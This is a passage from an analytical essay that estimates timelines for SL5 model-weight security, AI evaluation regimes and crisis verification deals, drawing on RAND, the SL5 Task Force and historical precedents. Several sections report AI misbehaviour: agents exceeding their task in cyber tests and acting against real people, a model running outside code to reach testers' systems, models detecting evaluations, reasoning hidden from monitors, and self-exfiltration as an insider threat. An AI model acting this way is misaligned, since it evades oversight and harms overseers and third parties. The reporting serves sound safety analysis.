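| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

For SL5, RAND also lists a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a component behaves as designed) for key hardware. Software and hardware must come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier.

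RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also judged that nobody could defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states. A company that moved its best model to SL5 would therefore have had to stop selling direct access to it, at least until someone invented safer hardware for serving customers.

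The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company could therefore complete everything on the SL5 list without knowing whether it had reached SL5. The best test would be an attack by people with a state's abilities, most of whom work for governments.

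### Requirements with long lead times

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft SL5 standard in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, up to $1 billion to spend, several years to work, and access that a state has built up over decades. Most of the draft's requirements are hard to add to a finished building.

The shielding is the clearest example. The rooms that hold protected systems must be enclosed with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling, and pipes, ducts and cables must pass through without breaking the seal. A datacenter has many of them because its chips need huge amounts of power and cooling. Adding the enclosure later would mean rebuilding the rooms around running machines or switching the machines off. Racks that hold the most sensitive models also need their own shielding, which must weaken radio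 signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, while still letting the rack's heat escape.

Chips are harder still, since nobody can add a security feature to a chip after it is made. The draft requires chips that control access to their own memory, so that a hacked server can't read the model. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on a separate processor in the server, and makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues warn companies to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being planned, and list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

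The network rules affect the choice of site. Each enclave that holds model weights must be in a single building. With the required cap on outgoing data, the time an attacker needs to copy a model is:

copying time = size of the model ÷ maximum outward data rate

A five-terabyte model would take 58 days to leave through a link capped at one megabyte per second. That rate is enough for a great deal of text, but far too low for the data that two datacenters exchange when they train a model together. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap might rule out training across several sites, and they are looking for ways around it. Unless someone finds one, a company must choose, before construction begins, a single site with enough land and electricity for its largest training run.

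Staffing rules take time because a company needs a vetting system before it can clear anyone. Only people in the highest of the five tiers may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technicians, needs a continuous escort. The company would collect disclosures modelled on the US government's clearance form, then check them using only the records that private employers may lawfully consult. Hackers also target such files. Ladish (2024) notes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the US government.

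The company must also isolate and screen data from outside, which could contain hidden instructions or examples designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues say that current screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that fully dealing with the threat will take research breakthroughs, which can't be scheduled. RAND had deliberately left measures that needed new research off its SL5 list.

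The requirements will probably keep growing. The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the datacenter as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions. Research secrets also need protection, and they exist in conversations and people's memories as well as on servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that protecting these secrets from the strongest attackers could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication. It advises companies that might ever need this protection to plan the slow parts now.

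### From "five years" to 2028 or 2029

The best-known estimate comes from RAND, which wrote that developing, implementing and deploying the necessary measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave five years as an example and did not break it down into steps. The figure also changed meaning as people repeated it. Ladish, speaking in February 2024 about RAND's interim report, described five years as the time that some of the research and development might take, in which case a working site would take longer.

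Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, later proposed a faster government programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It would be a national effort over two to three years, coordinated from the White House. The government would begin with a feasibility study for the buildings, then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and finally build full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo doesn't say how long each stage would take. Since full-scale construction would begin only after successful pilots, two to three years looks far too short for all three stages. It is more plausible as the time needed to develop the tools and prove them at a pilot site.

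The other dates come from the SL5 Task Force, the industry group behind the draft standard. In May 2025, its co-leader wrote in *Security* that the group's mission was to give American AI companies the option to deploy SL5 "within the coming three years", and ideally sooner (Thiergart, 2025). Its March 2026 draft gives 2028/2029.

| Estimate | Made in | Implied date | What would exist by then |
|---|---|---|---|
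| RAND | 2024 | 2029 | Measures developed and deployed |
| Nevo | 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | Tools for rapidly reaching SL5 |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | May 2028 | The option to deploy SL5 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | The option to deploy SL5, with activation within six months |

The Task Force may have pushed back its date, but its wording is too loose to be sure. So far it has added later dates to its forecast while keeping the earlier one. The option could still arrive in early 2028 and meet the original target. If it arrives at the end of 2029, the work will have taken 55 months instead of 36, an overrun of 53%.

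The target more clearly falls after the date when Thiergart thought SL5 would be needed. In the same talk, Thiergart said that the infrastructure work had to happen within one to two years, which meant by May 2027, and that the effort was probably already about three years late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that, on the default path, SL5 will likely arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

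The Task Force's dates are all for having the option to switch to SL5 within six months. Switching would cut off a company's public service and slow its researchers, while competitors at lower levels carried on. Nevo argues that companies will invest too little because of this competition and because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Even if SL5 is possible in 2029, companies may not be using it.

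### How secure the companies were by late 2026

Companies don't publish ratings on RAND's scale, so the available ratings are informed guesses. In February 2024, Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, put most leading companies between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart thought that most were just finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. If both were roughly right, the typical company advanced by less than one level in that time.

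The companies' security commitments in 2025 were modest. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic put a stricter internal standard into effect in May 2025, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, but the standard was not intended to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

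In 2026 the companies were more willing to interrupt their work. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. These incidents involved models acting outside their limits rather than thieves breaking in, but many of the same defences apply to both problems.

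On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff off capabilities work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

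The delay is good evidence that a leading company thought its security needed work and would make some sacrifice to improve it. But it will do little for SL5, because six weeks is too short to shield a building or redesign a chip. In that time a company can remove people's access to the weights, delete stray copies and close known holes in its software. RAND thought most of its urgent recommendations, which were of this kind, would take about a year even with priority.

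In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still did not meet all of their requirements, so a company that relied on those chips could not have met the draft in full, however good its guards and software were.

### Fast buildings and slow secure ones

The AI industry has a better record in construction than in other parts of the work. In 2024, xAI had 100,000 chips running in a former appliance factory in Memphis 122 days after it began work on the site. The company says it had been told to expect 24 months. It saved time by using an existing building and bringing in gas turbines for power, but these methods help little when a secure datacenter needs specially built walls.

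Purpose-built campuses take longer, but still only a year or two. Work on the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024. Its builder expected the first two buildings to have power in the first half of 2025, and they were running by September.

Secure government projects have a more mixed record:

| Project | Work began | Planned finish | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, first two buildings | June 2024 | First half of 2025 | By September 2025 |
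| US mapping agency's campus, St. Louis | November 2019 | 2025 | Opened September 2025 |
| National Security Agency datacenter, Utah | January 2011 | October 2013 | About May 2014 |
| Aurora supercomputer, Illinois | April 2015 (contract) | 2018 | Open to researchers January 2025 |
| US embassy office building, Moscow | 1979 | Early 1980s | 2000 |

The St. Louis campus of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, is a large building for secret work. It took almost six years but opened on schedule. The Utah datacenter is the closest match to an SL5 site. Measured from the start of construction, it took about 21% longer than planned, partly because electrical faults repeatedly destroyed equipment. Neither case is evidence that secrecy alone makes a building disastrously late.

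Soviet workers building the US embassy in Moscow made parts of it off-site, where American inspectors couldn't watch them, and hid listening devices in the concrete. The United States stopped work in 1985 and spent years deciding whether to repair the building or demolish it. It eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, using American workers and materials. Few projects face such a determined enemy, so the embassy is a poor guide to the average delay. But SL5 is meant to defend against that kind of enemy, and a company that found a hidden device in a finished datacenter could also have to choose between repairing the building and demolishing it.

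Aurora was late for a different reason. The laboratory that ordered it had a building and a contract, but the chipmaker Intel cancelled the chip originally planned for it and then delivered the replacement late. The government also asked for a much more powerful machine after the original date was set. An SL5 site that depends on a new security feature in its chips could be delayed in the same way, because the builder can't make up for missing chips.

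US government rules require an official to accredit a secure room after it is built and before anyone handles secret material in it. The official relies partly on records of who built the room and how, and a company without those records might have to open up finished walls. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief give the approval, which would save time, but Thiergart and colleagues admit they don't know whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

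An outside accreditor would also lack a complete set of standards. FAI, an American think tank, finds that existing standards don't sufficiently protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training to recover from faults. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model that a thief could use.

Security vetting has also been slow. The US government's target for Top Secret clearances has been 114 days for the fastest 90% of cases, but the actual time was about 18 months at its worst in 2018 and about eight months in late 2024. A new computer system for background checks was due in 2019 but was still unfinished five years later. Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for AI companies, many of whose leading engineers are not US citizens. A private system could be faster, but it would have less information about each person.

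### A critical path for one new site

These steps can overlap, so the total time is much shorter than the sum of their durations. Suppose a company decides in January 2027 to build one SL5 site for training its best models. The durations below are illustrative, but they roughly match the precedents and the chip schedules described earlier.

| Step | Months | Must wait for | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
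| A. Security design | 6 | Nothing | July 2027 |
| B. Land, power and permits | 12 | Nothing | January 2028 |
| C. Construction and shielding | 15 | A, B | April 2029 |
| D. Accreditation of the building | 6 | C | October 2029 |
| E. Chips redesigned, made and delivered | 36 | Nothing | January 2030 |
| F. Vetting system set up, staff cleared | 24 | Nothing | January 2029 |
| G. Installation | 6 | D, E, F | July 2030 |
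| H. Hostile testing and repairs | 6 | G | January 2031 |

Steps A, B, E and F can all start at once. The eight steps would take more than nine years if done one after another, but with the overlap they take four. The critical path is E, G and H, so a six-month delay in the chips delays the whole site by six months.

Construction has three months of slack, so building as fast as xAI did would not finish the site any sooner. But a 32% overrun, the average for complex buildings in the earlier comparison, would add almost five months to construction and delay the site by nearly two.

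Using existing chips would remove the longest step. Thiergart and colleagues describe an approach that could help, in which the company runs only software it has verified can't leak the model, though this would make the software harder to write. Even with existing chips, the site would be ready only three months sooner, in October 2030, because constructing the building would then determine the finish date. If the company also had suitable land with power and permits, the site would be ready in April 2030.

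The plan also depends on the building, the chips and the staff being ready at the same time. If each has an independent 70% chance of being on time, the chance that all three are on time is about 34% (0.7³).

On this plan, the company would have the kind of option the Task Force describes from July 2030, when the site would be six months from working. To have it by the end of 2029, the company would have had to decide by July 2026, even without the earlier uplifts for overrun. Companies that started slow steps such as chip design before then could still meet the target.

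A smaller site could be ready sooner. Nevo's pilot facilities would run models but not train them, so they would need far fewer chips and much less power, and might fit inside an existing government building. In an emergency, they could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. But the company would have trained that model somewhere less secure, where a state could already have copied it.

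## Evaluation regimes: estimates and precedents

An evaluation regime looks like the easiest of the three capacities to build because it needs little construction. By the end of 2023, governments and nonprofits had begun to write tests, hire specialists and gain access to models, though they still lacked legal authority to require that access. A test written for today's models may be too easy for next year's, however, so tests may need replacing much sooner than a shielded wall, which will still block radio signals six years after it is built.

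### A finishing line that moves

A building is complete once it is built. An evaluation regime is complete only while it keeps up with the models, so the sensible measure is coverage:

coverage = frontier models with valid, current test results ÷ all frontier models in use

A result is valid if the testers had enough access to trust it and the test was hard enough to reveal the danger. "In use" has to include use inside the company that made the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders should do more than test the finished model just before release. First, some of the worst risks may arise months earlier, for example if a misaligned model corrupts the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.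 Third, models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Suppose companies are using ten frontier models and outsiders have valid test results for eight, so coverage is 80%. If the companies start using two more that haven't been tested, coverage falls to 67%. If models then become good enough to pass every item in the test for some danger, coverage for that danger falls to zero. A regime can therefore be finished and later fall behind, so anyone who forecasts that it will be ready by 2028 should also say how long it will stay ready.

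### Two government institutes

Britain moved first, announcing a taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), and published its first results in May 2024. It studied more than 30 systems in two years, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding.

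The institute went from announcement to first tests in about seven months, which is very fast for a new public body. It could move this quickly partly because it tests models by agreement with developers and did not have to wait for a law.

The institute also shows how coverage can lapse. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task in one of its cyber tests and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. The institute resumed most of the work at the end of September. A pause of a month or two is short for a public body, but it can take up a large part of the time between model releases. Earlier that year, Anthropic had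 released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

The United States announced its own AI safety institute in November 2023. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads (an illustrative figure), that would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing power. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and published its first pre-release test, conducted jointly with Britain, in November 2024.

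The American institute's mandate then changed. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and its director left in February. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it toward standards, national security and American competitiveness, including tests of foreign models. By April 2026 it had another new director, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The institute took about a year to produce a result and had a different purpose seven months later. This kind of setback doesn't show up as a schedule overrun, because the institute was never late, and a forecaster who counts only the time to set up such a body will miss it.

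### Assessors inside the companies

Access has grown more slowly than testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for outside tests of early model versions to GPT-4, released in March 2023. In November 2026, three years and eight months later, OpenAI first agreed to have assessors working inside the company.

Between those dates, outside assessors began to review whole companies. The nonprofit METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. Repeated reviews are much better suited to changing risks than a single test before launch.

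In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. A government or a rival company would therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

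OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, and the company announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Company | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and their use | Six people, employee-like access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their controls | Six people for four months |
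| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitors | METR sets priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot with the nonprofit Transluce much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support that finding. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about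 such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

That restriction matters because Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to arise from internal use. The public could learn a good deal about released models but very little about the most capable ones. Apollo's terms are somewhat better for this purpose. Its team will study internal use directly, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential condition.

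Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but argues that it falls short of the pledge. Both judgments seem right. Transluce and OpenAI intend a more complete assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027. If that happens on time, the delay between promise and delivery will be several months, shorter than most of the delays described so far. The weakness is that both arrangements are voluntary, so either company could end its own.

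### Dates in law

Only a law can remove that weakness, but legislators can take a long time to pass one, and officials can then take a long time to make it work.

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force only in August 2024. The parts that apply to general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude then roughly kept to their schedule. A code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, an overrun of about 25% measured from August 2024. The duties began in August 2025 as planned, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. That power includes requesting access to a model to evaluate it, which neither the British nor the American institute can compel.

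The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, have gone much worse. They rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that specify what companies should test and record. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025. In October 2025, the bodies were still aiming for the end of 2026, which would take at least 86% longer than planned. The EU also postponed the obligations, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing how.

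| Measure | Law signed or in force | First planned date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | August 2024 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| EU standards for high-risk systems | Requested May 2023 | April 2025 | End of 2026 or later |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | August 2024 | August 2026 | December 2027 |
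| EU duties for AI in regulated products | August 2024 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Illinois's annual audits | July 2026 | 2028 | 2028 |

California's delay came almost entirely before the law passed. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. SB 53 took effect within about three months. It could start quickly because it mostly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the leading companies already had frameworks. New York's law imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law depends on a working science of evaluation or creates one.

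California's vetoed bill would have required annual outside audits from January 2026. Illinois will be the first state to require them, in 2028. That is two years later than California's legislature intended, though no agency has missed a deadline.

These cases suggest that a duty to publish something starts roughly on time, while a duty that depends on an agreed technical test can slip by a year or more. Illinois's audits could follow either pattern. They can begin without any new tests if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework. If auditors have to judge whether the model is safe, they will face the same problem as Europe's standards bodies and will have to hire from a small pool of experts. One organization in that pool, METR, says it works inside two companies, partners with AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

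### Tests that wear out

Frontier models are less familiar than the kinds of software the standards bodies are trying to describe, and people who test these models also have to keep writing harder tests. METR rates each task by how long it takes skilled humans, then finds a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

By March 2026 that method was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that there are few very long tasks, and that their human completion times are more often guessed than measured. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized METR for adding so few tasks since 2025 and for not testing models inside Claude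 Code and Codex, the developers' own coding tools, which let a model do considerably more.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on those involving coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested. For such models, a comparison with humans can show that their ability is high but can't measure it precisely.

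A short calculation shows how fast a test can wear out. Let headroom be the length of the hardest tasks divided by the length that the best model can now manage. Then:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original tasks. A test with a headroom of eight therefore lasts three doublings, or 12 months. If the testers take nine months to write the tasks, check them and time human experts, the test has three months of useful life left when they finish. Unlike a building, it would lose all its remaining useful life if it were three months late, an overrun of 33%.

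If the best model can manage a 24-hour task, a headroom of eight means tasks that take an expert 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Doubling the headroom adds only four months and requires tasks of nearly ten weeks, and ideally several experts should attempt each one.

The uncertainty also affects rules more than it affects trends. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error the size of the usual spread between human testers would change a single model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator that required extra safeguards at a measured time horizon of 24 hours could therefore impose them when the true horizon was only 10 hours, or not until it was 55. At a doubling time of four months, that would be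 almost five months too early or too late.

Longer tasks can fix this, given enough money and staff. It is less clear what would fix the problems that AISI reported in December. AI agents usually write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. For example, models now solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do this with problems that would take a strong maths competitor about 40 minutes, while the limit for the best earlier model tested was about six minutes.

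Test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Testers can't assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Suppose they run 100 trials and see no misbehaviour, but the model shows suspicion in 96 of them. If all 100 trials count, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3%. If only the other four count, they can be 95% confident only that it is below about 53%.

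Models also cheat on tests. AISI reports that during one cyber test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' own systems. AISI treats its count of detected cheating as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some cases.

AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026 it published a study, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated, so even specialists looking for the problem had been somewhat too optimistic about its timing.

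### Drugs and aircraft

Some older regulators were much faster than this, and others much slower. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, and the new aviation authority certified its first aircraft type ten months later, in March 1927. Inspectors could examine the design and watch the aircraft fly, and engineers already broadly agreed on what made an aircraft airworthy.

Drug regulation took longer because the science was harder. A 1906 law let the US government act against mislabelled medicines, but manufacturers did not have to show that a new drug was safe until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. In October 1962 Congress also required evidence that drugs worked, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued detailed rules on what counted as an adequate trial only in 1970. The FDA also had to review again the drugs it had approved since 1938.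 By 1984 it had ruled on about 3,300 of some 3,400 products and found about a third of those ineffective.

| Regulator | Founding law | Working test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | May 1926 | First type certified, March 1927 | 0.8 |
| Drug effectiveness | October 1962 | Detailed trial rules, 1970 | About 7.5 |
| Drug effectiveness, older products | October 1962 | Most products reviewed, 1984 | About 22 |

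AI evaluation resembles the second case more than the first, because laws and institutions tend to be created before anyone has agreed what a good test is. AI models can also change while they are being reviewed, a problem the FDA did not have with old drugs. But testing a model often takes only days or weeks, while a clinical trial can take years.

Aviation also shows that a regulator can fall behind even with 90 years of experience, legal authority and far more staff than any AI institute. By the 2010s the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 without fully understanding a new piece of flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and American airlines could not fly the model from March 2019 until November 2020.

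### Whether evaluation is the quickest of the three

There is a good case that an evaluation regime can be built quickly. An institute can open in rented offices, and its first tests need only computers and a willing developer. Britain took seven months to begin, and METR published an assessment three weeks after Anthropic announced its access. Evaluation can also grow one company or one risk at a time, more like a solar farm than a treaty inspectorate. Each stage is useful by itself, and a delay in one assessment doesn't hold up the others.

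This argument is sound for the first stages. A government that decided in January 2027 to set up a testing team could plausibly have results by the end of the year, especially if it copied Britain's methods. But hiring would limit the team's progress, and AI may not yet be able to make up for missing staff. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year ago.

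Legal authority takes much longer to establish. Europe took more than five years from proposing its AI Act to gaining the power to demand a model for testing, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. A government in a hurry could pass a shorter law than Europe's. It could also rely on voluntary access in the meantime, as Britain has done since 2023, though a developer may refuse when a test matters most.

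Validity is the part of an evaluation regime that nobody can estimate a date for. More staff can write longer tasks, but creating a test that a model can't recognise as a test, or finding a way to read reasoning that it doesn't write down, may require new discoveries. Until then, a regime could cover every frontier model, have legal force, and still classify a dangerous model as safe.

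## Whether crash programmes and AI labour can shorten the work

Most of the overruns described so far come from projects with ordinary budgets and priority. A frightened government could spend hundreds of times more than anyone spends on AI safeguards today, order suppliers to serve it first, and use AI systems in the engineering. Past averages might then be a poor guide to how long the work would take.

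A government could plausibly fund a crash programme. Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme, had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). That is more than 3,000 times what philanthropists gave to FlexHEG. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculate that the atomic bomb project took 0.4% of American GDP at its peak and the Apollo programme 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. They were considering a project to build AI faster, which they thought could bring the growth in computing power forward by about two years, so emergency money for AI will not necessarily go to safety.

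### A deal in weeks

An essay posted online in 2026 turns this objection into a plan. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The decision will come suddenly. A president who becomes alarmed about superintelligence will have weeks, as Kennedy had 13 days in the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.
2. Within two to four weeks, the United States can settle a first deal, relying on tools its officials already trust: spies, satellites, inspectors and export data.
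3. That deal will buy about three months.
4. During those months the government will run a Warp Speed for verification. The number of people working on the subject could grow a hundredfold or more.
5. Work done after the crisis begins will therefore have far more resources than work done before it.

The author concludes that researchers should prepare simple tools that officials could use immediately, and that most advanced mechanisms, such as highly secure chips, can wait.

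The second premise has some support. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, checking declared sites in person and relying on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). An inspector could also confirm by eye that a datacenter lacks the fast cables between racks that a large training run needs.

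The Cuban missile crisis is a limited precedent because missiles are easier to monitor from a distance than AI training. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed that inspectors would confirm the removal of the missiles, but Fidel Castro refused to let them into Cuba. The United States instead relied on aerial photographs and counted missiles on the decks of departing ships, which worked because missiles are large. A satellite can find a datacenter, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

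IFP, an American think tank, takes a similar view of what is possible today. It expects a reliable international agreement would need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting datacenters down. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power, which suggests existing tools are not yet good enough. Officials may trust their spies and satellites in general but still be unable to answer the president's question about a particular building.

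The three months in the third premise are a rough guess, and governments could extend a deal that was working. The essay estimates that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, which would give an American president some room to wait. But every extension would keep foreign inspectors in the buildings or leave expensive chips idle, and support for the deal could fade.

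### Where the two sides disagree

Thiergart and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, saying that the slow parts of SL5 "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent".

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the crisis plan is mainly about verification while SL5 is about theft and sabotage, and everyone involved wants early work on whatever must be ready on the first day. They disagree about when to start on things that nobody needs on the first day but that take longer to build than the first deal lasts. The crisis plan postpones these because they aren't needed until later, whereas Thiergart and colleagues would start them now because they take so long to build.

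The latest date to start work on a piece of infrastructure depends on how soon after a crisis begins it is needed and how quickly it can be built. Suppose a lasting deal requires chips with a new security feature three months after the crisis begins, and making those chips takes 24 months however much money the government spends. Work would have to start 21 months before the crisis, and nobody can know that date in advance. Cameras that take two months to install can wait until the crisis starts.

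So the plan's advice is sound for tools with short lead times, but wrong for chips and shielded buildings unless the first deal lasts for years. Premise 5 doesn't change this, because better funding speeds up a project only where spending more can reduce the time needed.

### Operation Warp Speed

Warp Speed is a good test of how much money can shorten a project. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 and aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021.

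| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| First doses by January 2021 | First vaccinations on 14 December 2020 |
| 20 million people vaccinated by the end of 2020 | Just over 3 million doses given |
| 100 million doses distributed by the end of 2020 | 63.7 million doses released by the end of January 2021 |

The first row is extraordinary because a new vaccine normally takes a decade or more. The second row comes from Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020), and the goal in the third comes from Stars and Stripes' *US has administered only 2 million coronavirus vaccine doses*. The programme delivered a tested product early but was late with wide deployment.

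The public goals were partly a management technique. WGCU (2021) reports that Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, said the programme had deliberately chosen ambitious dates, knowing it could miss them. The contracts specified only 55 million doses by the end of 2020. Readers of crash-programme forecasts should check whether a date is an estimate or a deliberately ambitious target.

The programme saved time mostly by running steps in parallel that are usually done in sequence. Companies overlapped the phases of their human trials and started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. One firm told GAO that it reviewed its data in three weeks before starting its largest trial, when the review might normally have taken six months. But all six companies still tested their vaccine on a small number of people before giving it to thousands, and regulators waited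 for about two months of safety data after vaccination, a wait that faster work could not shorten.

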